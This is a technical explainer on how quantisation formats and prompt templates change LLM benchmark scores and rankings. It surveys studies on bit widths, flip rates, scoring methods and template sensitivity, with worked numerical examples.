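Quantisation rounds a model's weights, which can make the model measurably worse. The rounding errors that hardware introduces are tiny by comparison, and they raise scores about as often as they lower them. 8-bit formats usually lower scores by less than 1 percentage point. 4-bit formats typically lower them by 1 or 2 points for models with 7 to 9 billion weights, by less for much larger models, and sometimes by 5 to 10 points for the smallest. The loss also depends on the quantisation method. Even when the score stays the same, several per cent of the individual answers may change.

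### Rounding a group of weights

A signed 4-bit code has 16 possible values, the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store weights this way, the software divides them into groups and gives each group a scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring values that the group can represent. Each weight w becomes a code q, and the engine later turns the code back into an approximate weight ŵ:

q = round(w / s),  ŵ = s × q

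Suppose a group contains the weights 0.7, −0.31, 0.06 and 0.12. The largest has to fit into seven steps, so the scale is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. The codes are 7, −3, 1 and 1, and the engine recovers 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The last two weights are now identical, although one was twice the other.

If the same group also contains an outlier of 2.8, the scale has to rise to 0.4. The engine still recovers the outlier exactly, but the other four codes become 2, −1, 0 and 0. Those weights are recovered as 0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0, so the larger scale has rounded two of them to zero.

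Smaller groups limit this damage, because each outlier then has fewer neighbours, but every group needs its own scale. With 16-bit scales, groups of 128 weights take 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits per weight and groups of 32 take 4.5. Some formats also store an offset for groups that are not centred on zero. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the formula for b bits:

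q = round((w − min) / (max − min) × (2^b − 1))

### Weights, activations and cache

Weight-only quantisation rounds the weights and leaves the activations in 16 bits. The engine converts the weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying by them, so the method reduces memory use and the time spent fetching weights, but not the amount of arithmetic. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

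Methods that also round the activations, such as W8A8 and W4A4, let the GPU multiply in the smaller format. Activations are harder to round because they change with every prompt and contain outliers up to 100 times larger than the average. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 78.9% on four benchmarks in 16 bits and between 78.5% and 78.7% with 8-bit weights and activations. With both in a 4-bit integer format, the average fell to 66.3%, even after a transformation meant to spread out the outliers. The loss can be much smaller with a larger model and another format. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, compared versions of a 375-billion-weight model with the same 4-bit weights and found that 4-bit activations lowered the average of three benchmarks by 0.74 points.

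An engine can also quantise its cache, which stores the attention layers' results for earlier tokens so that the engine doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, so rounding it to 8 or 4 bits saves memory in long conversations. Its format is set separately from that of the weights. In vLLM this takes one launch setting, so a model that an evaluator records as BF16 may be running with an 8-bit cache. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that this setting, which also moves the attention calculation to 8 bits, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.79 points. Four versions of the same model with 8-bit weights lost at most 0.11 points.

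### Methods and number formats

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately, as in the example above. It usually works well at 8 bits and poorly at 4, so most 4-bit methods run sample texts, called calibration data, through the model to find out which rounding errors matter.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in steps, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to compensate for the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that multiply large activations, where rounding errors do the most harm, and rescales them so that they lose less precision. SmoothQuant reduces outliers in the activations by dividing the activations by a factor and multiplying the matching weights by the same factor. This leaves their product unchanged and makes the activations easier to quantise, but the weights somewhat harder.

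FP8 is a floating-point number format rather than a quantisation method. It usually has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and like other floating-point formats it has finer steps near zero. Kurtić and colleagues used plain round-to-nearest for FP8, which needed no calibration data.

4-bit formats differ in which 16 values a code can represent. Integer formats space them evenly. NF4 spaces them to match a bell curve, with more values near zero, where most weights lie. The two 4-bit floating-point formats that Nvidia's recent GPUs support, MXFP4 and NVFP4, both use 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign, multiplied by the group's scale. According to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), MXFP4 has groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, whereas NVFP4 has groups of 16 and stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number.

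The table shows what each format does to the four example weights if 0.7 is the largest in its group. It leaves out a further scale that NVFP4 applies to a whole matrix.

| Format | Usual group size | Bits per weight | 0.7 | −0.31 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integer | 128 | 4.125 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NF4 | 64 | up to 4.5 | 0.7 | −0.276 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
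| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 0.703 | −0.352 | 0.059 | 0.117 |

MXFP4 gets even the largest weight wrong here because its scale must be a power of two, so it uses 0.125 instead of the ideal value of about 0.117. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) found that MXFP4's mean squared error was 1.4 times NVFP4's on random matrices with a bell-shaped distribution. *Four Over Six* (2025) traced NVFP4's loss of accuracy to values close to the largest in their group, where the format is coarsest because it cannot represent anything between 4 and 6 times the scale.

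### Losses by bit width and model size

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, quantised 12 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and tested them on 13 datasets. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations, mainly on three sizes of Llama 3.1. Both teams used the benchmarks from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which include MMLU and GSM8K. They prompted and scored some benchmarks differently, so the table gives only the percentage-point change in each model's average from its 16-bit score. Where Lee and colleagues used two implementations of GPTQ, the table shows both results.

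| Model | Lee: FP8 | Lee: GPTQ, 4-bit | Lee: AWQ, 4-bit | Kurtić: FP8 | Kurtić: INT8 | Kurtić: GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.07 | −10.14 | −5.72 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.35 | −1.81 | −1.69 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.13 | −1.26, −2.32 | −1.81 | −0.51 | +0.23 | −0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.21 | −0.25, −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | – | – | – | +0.10 | −0.59 | −0.01 |

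Lee and colleagues also give results for the 405B model, but say they did not measure its original accuracy because the runs would have taken too long. The 16-bit scores they list for it must therefore come from another set-up, so the differences between these and the quantised scores reflect both quantisation and whatever else changed.

The 1B model lost most on GSM8K, falling from 33.4% to 18.0% with AWQ and 8.0% with GPTQ. *K2-Horizon* found a similar pattern with size. In Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for llama.cpp, the average of seven benchmarks fell by 5.3 points for a 0.9B model, 6.9 for a 3.7B model and 2.1 for a 7B model, but did not fall for a 32B model. Its two smallest models also lost 0.9 to 3.3 points in formats with five to eight bits, whereas Lee and colleagues' 1B model lost almost nothing in FP8. The rule that 8 bits is safe is therefore less reliable for very small models.

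Quantisation lowers small models' scores more, so running a small and a large model in the same 4-bit format favours the large one. Models of equal size can also react differently. In Lee and colleagues' 16-bit results, Llama-3.3-70B leads Llama-3.1-70B by 79.33% to 78.76%. With AWQ applied to both, Llama-3.1-70B leads by 78.70% to 78.50%. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but an evaluator who ran only one of these configurations would have reported a different winner depending on which one they ran.

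Kübler and colleagues used a larger set of harder questions, about 25,000 for most models. Quantising the weights to 4 bits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.73 points and that of the 24B model Mistral Small by 0.87, and both losses were far too large to be chance. Llama-3.3-70B lost a statistically significant 0.61 points with 8-bit integer weights and activations. Its 0.20-point loss in FP8 was not significant.

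### Where the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues report that AWQ consistently beats GPTQ at 4 bits. Kurtić and colleagues found AWQ ahead by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on academic benchmarks, and GPTQ ahead by 2.9 points (8B) and 0.8 points (70B) on a set of chat and programming tests. They attribute the difference to a better way of choosing the scales, better calibration data and a wider choice of benchmarks. Lee and colleagues' own results suggest that these details matter more than the choice of method, since their two GPTQ implementations differ by 1.06 points on Llama-3.1-8B and AWQ falls between them.

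The two groups also disagree about 8-bit integers in the largest model. In Lee and colleagues' tests on version 2 of the leaderboard, Llama-3.1-405B scored 10.9 points lower with SmoothQuant than with FP8, mostly because of a collapse on one benchmark and large drops on two others. Lee and colleagues suggest that SmoothQuant was not designed for models of this size. Kurtić and colleagues also used 8-bit integers for weights and activations, but they combined GPTQ with activation scales recalculated for each token, and their model scored only 0.8 points below FP8, so the number of bits can't have caused the collapse.

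Oddly, Llama-3.1-70B scored lower with 8-bit GPTQ than with 4-bit GPTQ on the same leaderboard. Lee and colleagues describe this as a reverse trend in larger models. But two of the six benchmarks account for nearly all of the 8-bit version's loss, so a fault in one converted file or its evaluation seems more likely than a benefit from fewer bits.

### Reasoning and long inputs

In tests by Kurtić and colleagues, quantisation lowered the scores of reasoning models only slightly more than it lowers scores on ordinary benchmarks. They tested six models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME'24, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, with 20 random samples per question. Quantising the weights to 4 bits lowered the average score by 0.4 to 1.8 points for the five models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and by 3.2 points for the 1.5B model. *ReSET* (2026) warns that quantisation errors can build up over a long answer.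 This build-up may be real, but model size mattered more in these tests.

Results are mixed on whether quantisation lowers mathematics scores more than knowledge scores. Verma found that converting Llama-3.1-8B to NVFP4 lowered its score by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU, using 200 questions from each. Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between a task's difficulty and the drop in score. With AWQ, for example, GSM8K scores rose by 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and fell by 2.7 for Llama-3.3-70B.

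*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared five models at several precisions on four reasoning benchmarks. The largest drop in score was 3.1 points. For the two Llama models, all eight NF4 scores were 1.2 to 2.4 points below the FP32 scores, which is unlikely to be chance even if no single drop is conclusive. The paper is therefore too generous when it calls accuracy robust because all the confidence intervals overlap.

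Long inputs seem to make models more sensitive to quantisation, but the measured effects are modest. On RULER, a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, 4-bit weights lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.7 points and that of the 70B model by 1.1. With FP8, the losses were 0 and 0.3 points. *GSQ* (2026) cut most of the weights of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-weight model that its developer released in 4 bits, to 2 bits. The model kept much of its ability to handle long inputs, though results on the longest ones, up to 256,000 tokens, were more sensitive. Most published losses were measured on short questions, and *K2-Horizon* cautions that its scores do not establish how accurate its quantised models are at the longest inputs they accept.

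### When answers change but the score does not

Like a change of hardware, quantisation turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If the benchmark has N items,

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N

flip rate = (wrong to right + right to wrong) / N

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the flip rate as a measure of how much compression changes a model. They tested six quantisation schemes on five models and seven tasks. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept flips to about 1%. On GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning, the flip rate with one popular library was 10% to 25%.

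Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, counted every changed answer to 31,275 public questions. They used two models from Cloudflare that pick one option from a fixed list. Q8_0 is an 8-bit format for llama.cpp, and the NVFP4 versions use 4 bits for both weights and activations.

| Model and format | Changed answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Accuracy change (points) |
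|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0.00 |
| 9B, FP8 | 374 | 193 | 129 | 52 | −0.20 |
| 9B, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −0.36 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 |
| 27B, Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 |
| 27B, FP8 | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −0.11 |
| 27B, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

The Q4_K_M version of the 27B model got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, yet its total was only six lower. (The original ran in a different engine, which by itself changed between 67 and 156 answers.)

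The two kinds of flip nearly cancel out, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer has to change to the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between the two leading options. As with hardware errors, quantisation mostly changes answers with a small margin. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change at least twice as often. For example, if a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right, and 4% of the right answers become wrong while 9% of the wrong answers become right, it loses 28 items and gains 27.

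Random noise has the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues added small random numbers to Llama3-8B's weights, 8.2% of its GSM8K answers flipped, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 49.0%. Blagojevich and Sunderland's results also fit the explanation. The original 9B model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% of the answers that changed in NVFP4 and all that changed in Q8_0.

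*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this in reward models, which score other models' answers. If m is the margin between two answers' scores before quantisation, the margin afterwards is m + ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. In all 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 89% of the flips, where quantisation changed which answer scored higher, occurred where m was less than 2σ. The formula worked less well for ordinary language models acting as judges. For one 3B model, it predicted that at most 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of decisions but moved accuracy by only 0.07 points.

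The most extreme case is a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that an 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the original's answers. A copy with about 6 bits per weight was as accurate as the 8-bit copy but answered 15.8% of questions differently. A copy with 4-bit codes differed from the 8-bit copy on 44.0% of questions.

Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues argue that a quantised model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so a high flip rate is a defect in itself. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip without quantisation. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's marks flipped when they reran it unchanged or changed its engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU. Flip rates also failed to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. An FP8 version of the model flipped 8.7% of marks and lost no accuracy,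 while the version with an 8-bit cache flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. Kübler and colleagues have the better argument for someone comparing scores, because a score changes only when flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. Dutta and colleagues' concern applies to someone who relies on the individual answers.

Developers often publish another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and the quantised model assign to each token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) checked it against flip rates in 802 compressed configurations. When two configurations came from the same model and the same test text, the one with the lower divergence almost always had fewer flips. Across different models and texts, ranking by divergence was wrong in 10.8% of pairs, so KL figures from two developers'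 reports are a poor guide to which model quantisation degraded more.

### Why "4-bit" is not one condition

Two 4-bit files of the same model can differ in score by more than a model usually loses in going from 16 bits to 4. *QUASAR* (2026) compared four versions of one model, all in llama.cpp's Q4_0 format with about 4.5 bits per weight. The version made by plain rounding averaged 54.0% on seven benchmarks, and one made using calibration data averaged 56.4%. QUASAR's own version, which was trained further, averaged 58.7%, and one that Google had trained for 4-bit use averaged 59.1%. An evaluator who records only "Q4_0" would miss a difference of up to 5 points.

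More bits do not guarantee a better score. Blagojevich and Sunderland's NVFP4 file of the 27B model is 20.0 gigabytes and their Q4_K_M file is 16.6, but the Q4_K_M version was more accurate. The NVFP4 version rounds the activations as well as the weights, which probably explains at least part of its larger loss of accuracy.

Calibration data can favour some benchmarks over others. *GSQ* used texts about mathematics and programming to choose its 2-bit weights. The quantised model matched or beat the original on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark but did worse on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. A later version of the model, calibrated on more varied texts, showed a much smaller gap, but this was not a controlled test because the model had also changed. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough to calibrate an 8B model at 8 bits but lowered its accuracy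 at 4 bits.

A model's output also depends on the kernel that multiplies the quantised numbers. In an experiment by Chen that Blagojevich and Sunderland describe, swapping one 8-bit kernel for another inside vLLM changed every generated text. A faulty kernel or engine can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B in vLLM, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same file in another engine, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. An evaluator with only the vLLM result might have attributed the whole drop to 4-bit quantisation.

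### Models released in low precision

Some developers now train their models for low precision, so the version they release is already quantised. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The experts make up most of the model, and developers usually quantise only them, leaving the rest in higher precision.

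OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company did the later stages of training with the expert weights, which make up more than 90% of all weights, in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits each. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight overall. Kimi's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a similar approach with 4-bit integers. Its developer, Moonshot AI, simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it, because long reasoning had often made quantised models much worse. All its published benchmark results for the model come from the 4-bit version.

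*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) shows that developers quantise their models differently. Kimi K2 Thinking uses groups of 32 and keeps the attention layers and some other parts in BF16. DeepSeek's 4-bit release stores the experts in a 4-bit floating-point format and most of the other weights in FP8.

Setting every model to the same number of bits therefore doesn't treat them equally. At 4 bits, gpt-oss runs as its developer intended, while a model trained in BF16 loses accuracy. At 16 bits, the BF16 model is at its best, but gpt-oss gains almost nothing, because unpacking its 4-bit codes into a larger format doesn't restore the digits that rounding removed. Converting gpt-oss to a different 4-bit format rounds its weights a second time, though this need not do much damage. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, which describes a third party's conversion of a newer Kimi model from MXFP4 to 4-bit integers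 with larger groups, reports four benchmark scores within two standard errors of the published ones.

In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026) tested three models on five Bangla benchmarks, both in what they call full precision and in 8 bits. Qwen and Llama lost at most 2.5 points on any benchmark, but the smaller gpt-oss model fell from 44.0% to 18.8% on a test of common sense and from 58.4% to 26.8% on a test of elementary science. The researchers conclude that the choice of model and quantisation method matters more than the number of bits.

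Their gpt-oss baseline, which they label FP16, was the released model, whose expert weights were already in 4 bits. The "8-bit" version was a file called ShiningValiant3, a name that suggests someone had trained the model further, and it ran in a different engine. The 8-bit version scored within 2 points of random guessing on all five benchmarks. None of the other studies found nearly so large an effect from rounding to 8 bits, so a faulty file or a mismatch between the file and the software is a much more likely explanation.

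## How far does the prompt template change scores and rankings?

Rewording a prompt template usually changes a current model's benchmark score by a few percentage points or less. Researchers have reported changes of 20 to 76 points, but mostly with older models, odd characters in the prompt, or scoring rules that miss correct answers written in an unexpected form. In a comparison of two models, even a small change matters if the rewording raises one model's score and lowers the other's.

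### The parts of a prompt template

An evaluator can change each part of a template separately. The table shows two versions of each part for the MMLU question about silicon.

| Part | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | "Choose the best answer." | "Which option is correct?" |
| Layout and separators | Each option on its own line | All options on one line, separated by semicolons |
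| Order and labels of options | Oxide is last, as (D) | Oxide is first, as (1) |
| Worked examples | None | Five solved chemistry questions |
| Request for reasoning | None | "Think step by step." |
| Answer format | Left to the model | "Finish with 'Answer:' and a letter." |
| System message | None | "You are an expert chemist." |
| Chat template | Plain text | The model's own markers around the user's turn |

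The order of the answer options affects scores because some models favour a particular position in the list. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that read both images and text, corrected for this bias by reordering the options in a test of mental rotation. After the correction, none of six models reliably scored above chance with any prompt.

An evaluator can give models different system messages without intending to. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's public code for GPQA-Diamond uses a one-line system message for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one for two Claude models and none for reasoning models. Someone who compares these models with the default settings can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the system message.

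Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In one of them, the silicon question looks like this:

```
After considering the options, choose the best possible answer.
What is the most common naturally occurring form of silicon?
The following choices are available:
A: metallic element
B: sulfide
C: fluoride
D: oxide
State your answer as:
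'Answer: [choice]'
```

In another, it looks like this:

```
From the options below, select the response that you believe is correct.
What is the most common naturally occurring form of silicon?
Choices to consider:
1. metallic element
2. sulfide
3. fluoride
4. oxide
Response:
```

Suppose a model gets the question right both times. With the lettered template it will probably write "Answer: D", and a text pattern for a letter after "Answer:" will match it. With the numbered template it may write "4", "4. oxide" or just "Oxide". The same pattern matches none of these, so the item counts as wrong.

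Comparing token probabilities can also fail. With the numbered template, the model's next token is likely to be a digit, so an evaluator who still compares the letters A to D is comparing four improbable tokens. With the lettered template, the most probable next token may be the word "Answer", so the letters' probabilities at that position may be a poor guide to which option the model would choose.

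### Early studies

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the prompt's layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. The instruction and worked examples stayed the same, except to match any new option labels. The largest gap across 53 tasks and several models was 76 accuracy points, between two formats on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. The median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points.

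They also counted how often a format change reversed a comparison. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time, both for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair, the two opposing results were both statistically significant.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 200 paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks, and collected some 6.5 million answers. They measured how well the paraphrases agreed about the ranking of the models with Kendall's W:

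W = 12 Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all paraphrases, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For example, if two paraphrases rank three models in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78.

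On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the expected answer format, which may be one reason for the better agreement, though the tasks and models also differed.

In the study's best-known example, the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this pair of paraphrases because its two rankings agreed least, out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs for a task of that kind, and each score came from only 100 items, so some of the reshuffling must be due to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases.

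### What newer models show

Unusual punctuation can still cause very large changes in scores. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between worked examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. The gap between the best and worst character on MMLU was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and the choice of character could put any of the three first. Llama-3.1-70B was no more robust than the 8B model.

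For GPT-4o the gap was 45.6 points. The model averaged 69.3% over all the characters but scored 33.0% with its worst one, a question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. The gap is less alarming than it looks because few evaluators would separate examples with question marks, although Su and colleagues also saw large changes with more natural choices such as "#" and "&". A line break worked well as the separator. Stating in the prompt which separator it used also helped, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

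*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model lost with the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt, and additions include personas and emotional remarks. The typos and paraphrases altered the questions themselves, so those results are less relevant to templates.

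| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

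A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two closely matched models is enough to count. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, is more informative. Without worked examples, it was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. This is consistent with the table. Typos and spacing lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so the order didn't change much, whereas padding lowered some models' scores four times as much as others'.

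Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason first raised its accuracy but made it only slightly less sensitive to changes in the prompt. The most harmful typos and spacing changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points when it reasoned first and 2.8 points when it didn't.

Ordinary changes in what a prompt emphasises have smaller effects. *COMPASS* (2025) gave models programming tasks with instructions that stressed correctness, efficiency, both or neither. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high barely changed. Claude Opus 4's correctness score was 70.9 when the instruction stressed efficiency and 73.2 when it stressed correctness.

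Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test is a useful check because it used high reasoning effort and plausible settings. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. If the lowest and highest scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a gap of 6 is not statistically significant. Epoch AI also saw variation of this size when it repeated the same set-up. The test therefore gives no evidence of a prompt effect, but it can't rule out one of a few points.

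Epoch AI concludes that prompts usually matter little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks but matter more on agentic ones. For agentic benchmarks, it cites SWE-bench Verified, where changing the scaffold, the program that runs the agent, moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A scaffold supplies the agent's tools as well as its prompt, so the prompt may explain only part of these differences.

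### Sensitive models or rigid marking?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They ran seven models with their 12 templates on six benchmarks. The models were four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions, and used fixed rules for two of the benchmarks with written answers. The other method used an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer and decides whether the two answers match.

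The largest difference was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When Hua and colleagues compared option probabilities, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing would give about 25%. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives the judge's range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range can't have such a small standard deviation, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

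The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. With four models, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a pair's correlation from 1 to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
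| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

Only the first two columns of figures can be compared fairly, because conventional scoring of the multiple-choice questions covered only the four open models. The judge improved agreement between templates on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, but on GPQA-Diamond the order of the four models still often changed from one template to another. The higher figure of 0.90 includes three additional models, and adding models that are clearly stronger or weaker raises a rank correlation even if similar models keep changing places.

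The multiple-choice comparison also changes both the scoring method and whether the models write an answer, which they did only for the judge. A good text pattern applied to the written answers might have done as well as the judge. The results on MATH support this, because the conventional method there extracted the written answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one, and the rankings were just as stable as with the judge.

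Newer models are not the whole explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the generation that Sclar and colleagues tested, had a standard deviation across prompts of 14.1 points with conventional scoring and 1.8 with the judge. This is strong evidence that the scoring method inflated some of the early figures. It could also inflate newer ones. Romanou and colleagues asked models for an answer letter, so if padding led a model to answer in another form, the result would look like a loss of knowledge.

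But marking doesn't explain everything, because the separator can also change how a model processes the prompt. When Su and colleagues examined models' attention layers during a dictionary look-up task, good separators made those layers focus more on the parts of the examples that the models needed.

### Stable totals, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Gemma-2-9B's answers earned the same mark under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Whether the model was marked right therefore depended on the template for almost half of the difficult GPQA-Diamond questions, although Hua and colleagues present both figures as evidence that templates have little effect.

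Answers can vary this much while the total stays stable because gains on some items cancel losses on others, as with quantisation. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question 100 times with "Please answer" and 100 times with "I order you to answer". The success rate on single questions differed by up to 63 percentage points, and GPT-4o did better with the polite version on some questions and with the command on others. The difference over the whole benchmark was not significant.

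Romanou and colleagues give a formula for separating the two kinds of variation. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of prompt variants under which the model gets item i right. Then

Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model. The second measures how much the prompt matters within an item. Items the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the second term, and items it gets right half the time add the most. The second term made up about half of the total for most of the open models and at least a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares include the effects of typos and any randomness in the answers, so changing only the template would give lower figures.

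In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found something similar in four models. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual items came from the interaction between phrasing and item. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every item, so there may be no "good" template to find.

### Embedding models and judges

Two studies from 2026 found strong prompt effects in tasks that Hua and colleagues didn't test.

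Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find, classify or group similar texts, and many accept a short instruction describing the task. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six of these models, with up to 0.6 billion weights, on 11 retrieval, classification, clustering and similarity tasks, using about 40 instructions per task. Any of the six, including the one that normally came last, could rank first when it received its best instruction for each task and the others received their worst.

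This worst case requires one person to choose every model's instructions. More realistically, a developer picks the best instructions for their own model while the others keep their defaults. That moved one model from fifth place to third. Embedding models write no answers, so rigid answer matching can't be the cause. Prompt sensitivity can therefore be real, but this result is only weak evidence of how large it is in large models that answer questions.

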